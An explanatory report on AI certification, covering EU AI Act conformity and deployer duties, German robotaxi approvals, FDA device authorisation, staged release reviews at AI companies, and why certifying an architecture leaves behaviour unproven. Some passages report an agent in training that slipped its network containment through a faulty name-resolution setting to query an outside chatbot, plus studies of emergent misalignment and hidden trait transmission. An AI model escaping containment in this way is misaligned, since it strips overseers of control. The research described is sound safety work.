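Documentation is particularly sparse for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Some developers may have done unpublished tests, so the index measures what a customer can find out, not how much testing took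 place.

### The case for publishing

A notified body can see signed test reports and, where necessary, training data that the public never sees. But only a few people carry out the assessment, and they have to keep what they learn confidential, so an error they overlook may stay hidden until the system harms someone.

Publishing a system's documentation lets many more people check it. The RIOT team could rebuild and test the emotion-recognition model because its original developers had published the code, a description of the architecture and tables of its mistakes. If the maker of the ranking tool published its test results for each group of applicants, a trade union might notice that the "100% success rate" for applications in Polish came from only two people. An auditor might notice this too, but could miss it if short of time.

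Outside scrutiny of published documentation only works if the documents are detailed enough and someone reads them. Outsiders also cannot suspend a certificate or take a product off the market themselves, although they can complain to an authority with the power to do so.

Companies have reasons to limit what they publish. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes time and staff, and that details about training methods or data can help competitors. These concerns apply much less to test results. The software company could publish its test method, the number of applicants in each group and the error rates without revealing how it trained the tool. An outsider would learn more from this information than from most descriptions of the architecture.

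### False claims of conformity

The AI Act deals with some false claims directly. The European Commission's *Article 83* requires an authority to order a provider to correct the problem if the provider has affixed the CE marking improperly, has no declaration of conformity or an incorrect one, has not registered its system, or cannot produce the technical documentation. If the provider does not comply, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales, or have the system recalled or withdrawn.

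Misleading an authority or notified body in reply to a request is a separate offence, with a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A developer with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €20,000 for misleading an authority and €60,000 for breaching its duties as a provider. No company can have been fined for breaching the duties of providers of high-risk systems, because those duties do not apply yet.

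These rules do not cover the green badge on the repository, because Article 83 does not mention the word "certified" and a README is not a reply to an authority's request. If the developer sold a finished recruitment tool, an authority could act on the missing declaration of conformity. For a design and some code, the law on misleading advertising is a more likely remedy. Under EU consumer law, falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product is always unfair, and separate rules protect business customers from misleading advertising.

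The United States has already used general law of this kind against a conformity claim about an AI product. accessiBe advertised that its tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that this was untrue and in January 2025 announced an order requiring the company to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims without evidence.

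The guidelines contain specific criteria, so investigators could compare the advertised claim with actual websites. "Certified for high-risk deployment" refers to no criteria, so it is harder to show that the software falls short. A regulator would probably find it easier to challenge the word "certified" by asking the developer who certified the software.

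## Approval to deploy a system in a particular setting

Suppose the maker of the ranking tool properly tests version 3.2, writes the technical file and signs an accurate declaration of conformity. An employer in Hamburg still has to decide whether to use the tool for its warehouse jobs. A third of the applicants for these jobs write in Polish, and two recruiters handle 900 applications a month. The maker knew none of this when it assessed the tool.

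A deployment certification would address the employer's question by approving an identified version for a stated use, place and set of conditions. For the ranking tool, it might read: "Version 3.2, for ranking applications in German to the Hamburg warehouse, provided that a recruiter also reads a random tenth of the applications below the cut-off, until 31 December or the next update." The word "certification" is slightly too strong, since the employer may well give this approval itself.

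The AI Act creates no general approval for deploying a high-risk system in a particular setting. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that public authorities do not evaluate and authorise high-risk systems under the Act. The Act distinguishes three stages. A provider places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU. It puts the system into service when it supplies it to a deployer for first use, or starts using it itself. Use is everything the deployer does with the system afterwards. The provider must complete the conformity assessment before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, but deployers can normally start using it without anyone's permission.

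The main exceptions concern the police. If national law allows them to use live face recognition in public places, a court or independent authority must authorise each use, although in emergencies the authorisation can come shortly afterwards. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect usually need authorisation within 48 hours. A judge in such a case decides whether the search is justified, which is a different question from how often the software misidentifies people.

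### What the declaration leaves to the employer

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which start to apply on the same date as the provider's. As the deployer, the employer must follow the provider's instructions for use. If these restrict the tool to applications in English and German, the employer has to handle Polish applications some other way. If it runs them through the tool anyway, it cannot rely on the provider's declaration.

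The employer is also responsible for the input data it controls, which must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If its online form has no field for a forklift licence, the tool will rank licensed drivers no higher than anyone else, however well it performed in the provider's tests. The provider could not have found this problem, because the form belongs to the employer.

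People with the necessary competence, training, authority and support must oversee the tool. If the two recruiters each have 30 hours a month for reading applications and spend five minutes on each one, together they can read 720 of the 900, so they could not follow an instruction to check every low-ranked application. The oversight duty is stricter than the Act's general duty on AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

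Once the tool is running, the employer monitors it and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

A local trial would be the obvious way to find many of these problems, but Article 26 does not expressly require one. The employer could run the tool on last year's applications, without acting on the rankings, and see which good candidates it would have missed. The employer probably knows applicants' ages but not their ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amended Act allows, but does not require, deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data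 would do. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass it on, so the employer could not simply send it to the software company for analysis.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This applies to public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and companies using AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city council using the ranking tool to hire would describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the tool, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It would then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but would not have to wait for approval. The amendments let deployers refer to their existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the AI Office must provide a template.

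The private employer in Hamburg does not have to do the Article 27 assessment, although data protection law will usually require a separate assessment for software that profiles job applicants. The employer's duties under Article 26 may not apply for some years. The exemption for systems already on the market covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. If the software company can keep selling an old version without assessing it, its customers can apparently use that version without following Article 26.

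An employer can also take on much heavier duties by accident. If it tells a general-purpose AI office assistant to rank applicants, which is a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must complete a conformity assessment. The assistant's original maker must then supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. If the terms of use include that restriction, the employer could have a provider's duties but very little of the information needed to fulfil them.

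### Driverless vehicles in Germany

German road law separates the product from its setting much more clearly. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that Germany already allows robotaxis in principle. They are "Level 4" vehicles, which drive without a human driver under defined conditions. Three decisions are required before a robotaxi can carry anyone on a public road.

| Decision | Who applies | Who decides | What it covers |
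|---|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | Manufacturer | Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | The vehicle's technology |
| Approval of the operating area | The vehicle's keeper | State authority, or the federal motorway company for roads it manages | Named roads or districts, for that vehicle |
| Registration | Keeper | Registration authority | One individual vehicle |

The manufacturer must show the KBA, among other things, that the vehicle can put itself into a "minimal-risk condition" when it cannot continue. A 2021 text from the Bundestag, the German parliament, defines this as stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. A human technical supervisor can also order the stop remotely.

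Approval of the area where a vehicle may drive is separate from the vehicle's permit. The government's 2021 bill, in the copy held by the legal database juris, requires the keeper, typically a transport company, to apply to the state authority for approval of the operating area. Suppose a company wants to run a shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, on a route with a tram crossing, a school, and a bend where parked vans hide pedestrians. The permit alone cannot show that the shuttle handles these well. If the company later extends the route to a housing estate, it needs approval for the new roads even though the vehicle is the same.

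Registration comes last. It links a single vehicle to a keeper and a number plate, and adds little evidence about how the vehicle drives. A company carrying paying passengers also needs a licence under passenger transport law.

European approval does not replace local approval. According to the Bundestag's research service, EU type approval for automated vehicles is valid throughout the Union, although for Level 4 vehicles it has so far covered only small series. In Germany, the vehicles may still drive only in an area that a German authority has individually approved. The AI Act has little bearing on these approvals because it leaves vehicles to sector law.

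Germany's framework has been in force since 2022, but experience with it is limited. Fischer and Hartmann, in *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels*, reported in November 2025 that driverless technology had run on German roads only under test permits, with a safety driver on board. State authorities therefore had no experience of approving an operating area. In June 2026 they still lacked an agreed way to test vehicles on site. That month, AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* reported that the association of German testing companies had tried out a road test for operating-area approval of robotaxis in Berlin, using a research car from the Technical University of Munich.

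So the German rules show how a legislature can divide the decisions. They cannot yet show whether local approval prevents accidents.

### Authorised software in an American hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for an intended use and leaves most questions about the setting to hospitals and doctors. Software that checks mammograms for tumours counts as a device, so its manufacturer needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it.

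Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use a procedure called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison with an older product. Under FDA regulations, a 510(k) clearance does not denote official approval of the device, and a manufacturer that implies otherwise is breaking the law.

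FDA authorisation shows a hospital that the manufacturer may sell this software for this purpose and that federal reviewers have examined evidence for it. The FDA publishes a summary, which may include the number of scans the manufacturer used in its tests and the machines that produced them. Some authorisations also cover changes the manufacturer planned in advance.

FDA authorization of software that reads mammograms does not establish how well the software will work in a particular hospital. The hospital's mammography machines may be older than those used in the tests, or its patients may be younger, with denser breast tissue that makes tumours harder to see. Its radiologists may also start skimming scans on which the software has marked nothing. A study submitted to the FDA could have measured the software's accuracy correctly and still have missed this change.

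Doctors may use a device for purposes the FDA has not authorised. If the FDA authorised the software for screening women without symptoms, a doctor can still use it for a patient who has found a lump, because federal law prevents the agency from interfering with how practitioners use a lawfully marketed device for their own patients. The manufacturer is not allowed to promote that use, and the evidence the FDA reviewed may not apply to it. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The hospital normally has to report serious injuries only to the manufacturer.

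Mammography is unusual because US law also requires the facility to be certified. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a clinic needs a certificate from the FDA or an authorised state, and inspectors normally visit every year to check the X-ray equipment, the staff's qualifications and the quality of the images. They do not check how well the software used to read the scans performs at that clinic, because Congress designed the certificate to deal with poor images and poorly trained staff. A certified clinic can therefore use authorised software whose performance there has never been tested by anyone outside the clinic.

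### Sandboxes, trials and filings

Some official procedures that resemble permission to deploy have a narrower purpose. In an AI regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. Under the amended AI Act, every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others, and the AI Office may set up another for systems it supervises.

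Participation ends with an exit report, which describes the activities and results. Authorities and notified bodies must take the report into account favourably, and it may speed up a later assessment, but it does not replace one. Ahern lists the drawbacks for providers: they may have to reveal confidential information, they cannot obtain a relaxation of the rules, and they leave without a presumption of conformity. Providers still have one incentive to take part, because authorities may not fine them for infringements in the sandbox if they follow the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith. The software company could truthfully advertise that version 4 "completed the German AI sandbox", but an employer would need the exit report to know whether it did well there.

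Providers can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. An authority must approve the test plan, but if national law allows it, the plan can count as approved when the authority has not replied within 30 days. Tests may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The 2026 amendments extended these rules to AI in products such as medical devices, and let member states create similar arrangements for vehicles and machinery.

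Approval of a trial resembles deployment approval in form, since an authority approves a particular system for a particular place and period. But the trial is held because the system's safety or accuracy is still in doubt. The requirement that participants consent also limits what the trial can show. Applicants who distrust software, perhaps because a similar tool has rejected them before, are more likely to refuse, so the trial will miss some of the people for whom the tool works worst.

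China uses a filing system for generative AI. Under interim measures issued in 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the internet regulator examines the submission before the service opens to the public, so a "filing" works much like a licence. The assessment concentrates on the service's output, including prohibited political content and discriminatory answers. A company that builds an app on a model with a completed filing can usually register through a simpler procedure. The measures do not apply to AI that a company does not offer to the public, which would probably exclude an employer's internal system for ranking applications. A chatbot's filing number therefore gives an employer no reason to think that the underlying model ranks people fairly.

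### Release decisions inside AI companies

AI companies make their own deployment decisions, and some now make them in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the process in detail. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

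During research, OpenAI trains and tests models without an internet connection. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring at this stage, because it does not think training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it may have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

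Far more people use a model once it is deployed externally, and some of them are malicious. OpenAI runs further evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools, reviews the alerts from internal use and publishes a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

The evidence for a stage should ideally form a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. The author of a safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The main claim might be that a model in training cannot do harm through the internet. Three smaller claims could support it:

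- The model's isolated environment and the network boundary block every connection.
- Monitors will notice if a connection gets through.
- Staff or software will then stop the model before it does damage.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows why it helps to separate claims about containment from claims about monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Containment failed, but monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later. The job was not stopped for about two and a half hours, which would be a long delay if a model were doing something more harmful. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since introduced a central control that can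 halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new levels of capability bring complexity that is hard to foresee. A reactor's safety case can draw on decades of data about pumps and valves, but no comparable data exists for a model more capable than any before it.

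At OpenAI, the people who decide whether to deploy a system all belong to the company. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has been revising its rules since, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Under the November arrangements, the advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee still oversees them.

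This makes the review first-party, however strict it is. OpenAI builds the model, chooses the tests, judges the results and earns money from a release. Outside experts also contribute evidence. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Their findings could embarrass the company into delaying a release, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

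Other developers work in a similar way to OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies commonly provide for evaluations at set times and some internal and external oversight, although each policy is different. Californian and EU rules require certain developers to have a safety framework, but do not require a regulator's approval before each release.

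A staged review takes the setting into account, since the same model can pass for internal use and fail for release, but the settings are very broad. "External deployment" covers helping a pupil with homework, processing a hospital's paperwork and ranking job applicants. If the software company builds its tool on an OpenAI model, the Hamburg employer can infer from the model's release that OpenAI found the general risks acceptable, but nobody at OpenAI considered whether the employer's two recruiters have time to read the applications.

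### One approval or thousands

The practical objection to approving every setting is the amount of work. If 3,000 employers buy the ranking tool and an assessor spends three days on each, that comes to 9,000 days, or a year's work for about 40 people. The assessors would have to repeat this work after each major update. Most of the 3,000 reports would probably repeat one another, and small employers might go back to reading applications in a hurry, which has also led to unfair decisions.

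Local approvals can also be inconsistent. A 2021 paper from Germany's upper house, reproduced by umwelt-online, warned that operating areas might come under the roads authority in one state, the registration authority in another and a new body in a third. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that differing state and local practice must not block driverless transport. It wants binding national criteria soon and a single authority, such as the KBA, later. Bitkom's members would gain from quicker approvals, but under its proposal a central authority would still examine each operating area. Its complaint is therefore about who approves the setting and by what criteria, not about the need for approval.

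The argument for local approval is that some hazards exist only on site. Testing at the software company could not have revealed the missing forklift field or the recruiters' lack of time.

A local assessor has limits too, and usually cannot measure error rates for small groups. Suppose the employer finds only 12 suitable applicants who wrote in Polish last year, and a Polish-language version of the tool places nine of them in the top fifth. That is a success rate of 75%, but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so the tool could be excellent or could miss half the good candidates. An assessor at the warehouse can establish with near certainty which questions are on the form, which languages applicants use and how many hours the recruiters have. The provider usually cannot establish these things, but it can measure error rates for small groups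 because it has data from many employers.

Providers, employers and authorities could therefore divide the work. The provider could test error rates on large samples and state the conditions under which they hold, in terms a customer can check. Each employer would then confirm that its own setting meets those conditions, and authorities could inspect a sample of employers. Articles 13 and 26 already provide for much of this, but they do not require the provider to state its conditions so precisely or the employer to record its check. A one-page record, signed before first use, would take a small employer perhaps an afternoon.

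Prior approval by an outside body makes more sense when much of the danger depends on the setting and a mistake could kill someone before anyone notices a pattern. A driverless shuttle beside a school meets both conditions. The ranking tool meets neither as clearly, but its mistakes are harder to see than a collision and may continue for years, so inspections after deployment would probably protect applicants better than a permit issued beforehand.

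## Why certifying an architecture does not certify behaviour

The small developer that labelled its recruitment software "certified" had published a design in which one module deletes each applicant's age, sex and nationality, and a language model scores the remaining information. Suppose a competent, independent assessor examines and certifies that design, and the maker of the ranking tool then builds version 4 on it. An employer may learn something useful about version 4 from the certificate, but probably not how it ranks people.

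### Networks, systems and organisations

"Architecture" can mean the design of a network, the design of a whole system, or the control structure of an organisation.

A network's architecture consists of its layers, their sizes and their connections. Most language models are transformers, in which "attention" layers relate each piece of a text to the others. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion numbers called weights. Its architecture fixes where each weight is used in the calculation, but not the weight's value. A buyer therefore learns no more about a tool's behaviour from the label "transformer-based" than from a notified body's technology code.

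A system's architecture includes everything around the model. For version 4, this would be the deletion module, the model's instructions, the database of applications, any tools the model can use, and safeguards such as a second model that checks the first one's output. Researchers call the software around a model a harness or scaffold.

An organisation's control structure determines who may approve a new version, who handles complaints and who can take the tool offline. Auditors of management systems examine this kind of architecture.

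### Four steps from design to behaviour

The case against relying on a certified design has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems with the same architecture can behave differently if their weights, prompts or tools differ.
2. A system's behaviour also depends on its inputs and surroundings.
3. Someone who reviews only the design observes neither the effects of the weights, prompts and tools nor those of the inputs and surroundings.
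4. Approval of the design alone therefore does not establish how the system behaves.

The argument needs little support for control structures, because a company can follow its procedures and still sell a poor tool. For networks and systems, one example is enough to prove the first premise, but a customer also needs to know how large the differences are in practice. Several recent experiments have measured them.

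### One design, different results

The clearest evidence about weights comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every sample answer contained a security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so further training alone does not explain it.

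The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights and not its network design, so a reviewer comparing the two models' designs would have found no difference.

A system's design can also stay the same while the model inside it changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same instructions for screening job applicants. The models judged pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, favoured applicants with Black-sounding names by 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear difference. A diagram of the screening system that labelled the model only as "language model" would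 have been the same for all of them.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) did the reverse, keeping each model fixed and changing its harness, the software around it. Four models handled 156 customer cases in a simulated bank with each of five harnesses. In one harness, the model had the bank's full rulebook in its instructions. In another, it had to search for the relevant rules, and in a third, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the bank carried it out. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer but only 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. For another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others was suggestive but not conclusive.

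Giving a model documents to consult can also unexpectedly make its responses less safe. According to *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2% when it used retrieved documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that 94.7% of the documents retrieved in the earlier research were safe, so harmful documents do not seem to be the main reason for the increase.

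The effect of a scaffold on a model's safety can be small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models, alone and in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of that drop may come from the measurement, because this scaffold often lost the multiple-choice options when it split the question.

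The averages also hide large differences between models. One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on this test than it did alone, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. So the first premise is true, but changing the scaffold may change a model's behaviour a great deal or not at all, and the only way to find out is to test the two together.

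### One system, different applications

The second premise concerns behaviour once the weights, prompts and tools are fixed. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 102 fictional candidate profiles for 17 occupations. They presented each profile in five ways, including bullet points, paragraphs and more polished prose, without changing the qualifications. A language model scored each résumé separately, and the researchers checked which candidate in each pair scored higher.

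The most accurate model put the stronger candidate first in 78.1% of the pairs where one was better qualified, but its decision about a pair changed 29.6% of the time when the presentation changed. For the other language models, that figure ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. Some of these changes are minor, because a move from a tie to a narrow preference counts as a change, and about one pair in five consisted of equally qualified candidates. The sample was also small, and the models had at most about eight billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Even so, the use of bullet points could affect whether an applicant gets an interview.

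The employer's information can matter as much as the applicant's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that showed almost no racial or gender bias in simple hiring tests when told not to discriminate. They then added realistic details to the prompt: a company's name and location, text about its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The employer in Hamburg would probably add such details, and the maker of the ranking tool could not have tested every careers page in advance.

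In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the other direction when they asked models to estimate a salary instead of making a hiring decision. They gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories, education and skills. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Part of the gap came from the wording, since a male version might mention a "technical lead" where the female version had a "people manager". In a smaller experiment, the versions differed only in name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave the male version a higher estimate when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when it described a senior expert.

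By contrast, 10 of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women when deciding whom to call. The studies used different models and résumés, so their results are compatible, but they mean that "unbiased" is not a fixed property of a hiring system. None of these experiments tested a commercial hiring product, which might have safeguards that these simple prompts lacked.

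### What a reviewer of the design can see

The third premise is true of some reviews and false of others. A detailed system design may include the full prompt and a list of tools, which lets the reviewer spot obvious mistakes. But reading an instruction not to discriminate does not show whether it works. In Karvonen and Marks' experiments, models became biased even though their prompts contained such instructions.

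Giving the reviewer more material does not necessarily help. Nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading billions of weights, and even the training data can be misleading. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a careful reviewer would have seen only harmless-looking numbers in them.

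A full assessment under the AI Act also draws on test reports, so the argument's premise does not hold there. The argument applies to certificates that cover only a design, and to the parts of a broader assessment that consist of reading a description of the design.

### What a design can rule out

Some designs do constrain behaviour. Suppose version 4 gives the language model an account that can read applications but cannot write to the database. If the access control works, the model cannot delete or alter an application, whatever its weights, its prompt or the text an applicant submits. Checking the design and its permissions can establish this more firmly than any number of trial runs, because the check also covers inputs that no tester thought of.

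In the simulated bank, Huyut set no such limits and let the tools carry out every action the models requested, including forbidden ones. The most common failures involved rules that depend on dates, such as a 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan agreement, and occurred in every harness. The reviewer reduced overall violations from 9.6% to 6.4% but did not help with loan withdrawals, probably because it was a copy of the same model and made the same mistakes. An ordinary program built into the withdrawal tool could have counted the days correctly and blocked every late withdrawal.

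This objection is serious. If "behaviour" includes everything a system might do, the argument's conclusion is too strong, because approval of a design can be evidence that certain actions are impossible. Companies should probably rely on such limits more than they do, especially when a model can move money or delete records.

One limit of the objection is its condition "if the access control works". The agent that contacted an outside chatbot during training at OpenAI in September got out through a faulty setting, which a reviewer could have found only by checking the actual configuration. To check the access control in version 4, someone has to log in with the model's account at the employer's site and try to change an application.

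An architectural constraint gives assurance only about the behaviour it blocks. A model that ranks forklift drivers can still place the best one nine-hundredth even if it cannot write to the database. No access rule can prevent this, because ranking people is the tool's purpose.

The deletion module has the same weakness, because the model may infer a deleted field from the rest of the application. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. Some listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. This was enough to produce racial bias, although the researchers acknowledge that a college's name can also signal prestige or region.

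The researchers also tried a more fundamental change to the system. They identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and set them to a neutral value while the models ran. Differences in interview rates typically fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, even with the realistic company details. A better design can therefore improve behaviour across many settings. But the researchers had to run the models with and without the change to learn that it worked, because a description of the design would have looked just as promising if it had failed.

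### Proofs and their assumptions

Formal verification is the most rigorous way to show that a system stays within a limit. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the system must always or never do, and then proves mathematically that a description of the system satisfies it. The guarantee covers only what the specification states, and it depends on the proof's assumptions.

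For version 4, the specification might be "No action by the scoring model changes a stored application". The proof could assume that the database enforces its permissions, that the model has no other account, and that no other program writes the model's output into the applications. If the company later starts saving each applicant's rank in the application record, the last assumption becomes false, and the proof, though still valid, no longer applies to the tool.

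Quality is harder to specify than an exact property such as "never changes a stored application". Nobody has an exact definition of "ranks suitable applicants highly", so an engineer cannot prove that a system does this. An engineer can prove related statements, for example that an applicant's name never reaches the model, but these cover only part of what an applicant means by fair treatment.

Even the narrow question of whether a small change to an input could alter a neural network's output is computationally very hard to answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that answering it completely for a common type of network is "NP-complete", meaning no known method can solve every case efficiently as networks grow. Most current research is therefore on weaker guarantees that take less computation.

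### A mathematical certificate for one scan

Randomised smoothing is one of the simplest of these methods. Take the software that reads medical scans, and suppose it answers either "suspicious" or "clear". The method makes many copies of a patient's scan, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the software on all of them. The most common answer becomes the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this result cannot change if someone alters the original scan by less than a distance R:

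R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **σ** (sigma) is the strength of the noise, measured as its standard deviation. Here each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1.
- **pA** is the probability that the software gives the most common answer for a noisy copy. To be safe, the calculation uses a low estimate.
- **pB** is the probability of the second most common answer, for which the calculation uses a high estimate.
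- **Φ⁻¹** converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Likewise, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.
- **R** is the certified radius, the distance within which the answer cannot change. To measure the distance between two scans, square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the software classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "suspicious" and 10% as "clear". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Someone could change one pixel by up to 0.64, or a hundred pixels by up to 0.064 each, and the result would still be "suspicious".

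The proof works because a small change to the scan shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, after a change of 0.32, the software would still answer "suspicious" for about 74% of the copies. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and beyond that "clear" could win the vote.

The certificate covers only this scan, because another patient's scan would produce different votes and need its own calculation. It also covers only changes that are small by this measure. If a different scanner makes every pixel of a million-pixel image brighter by 0.01, a doctor would hardly notice, but the distance is 10, far outside the certified radius. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, so it does not cover a hospital that runs the original software once per scan, without the noise.

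The probabilities are also estimates. Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that the certified radius was wrong. More importantly for the patient, Brau and colleagues point out that such a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the software misses a tumour, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss the tumour in slightly altered versions of the scan.

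The proof does not depend on the network's design. The radius comes from running the trained software on a particular scan, so even this mathematical certificate does not certify an architecture.

### Building the guarantee into the network

Other methods do use the design. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the layers limit how quickly the answers' scores can change with the input, and in many versions this limit holds whatever weights the network learns. The certified radius then depends on the gap between the top two scores. With the usual limit of 1, the radius is that gap divided by √2, so a gap of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.35. Calculating the radius takes one run of the network.

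This is the best case for certifying an architecture, because the design guarantees something about every trained version. But the lead still depends on the weights and the image. Brau and colleagues note that if engineers build such a network without training it for large leads, its certificates will be correct but too close to zero to be useful.

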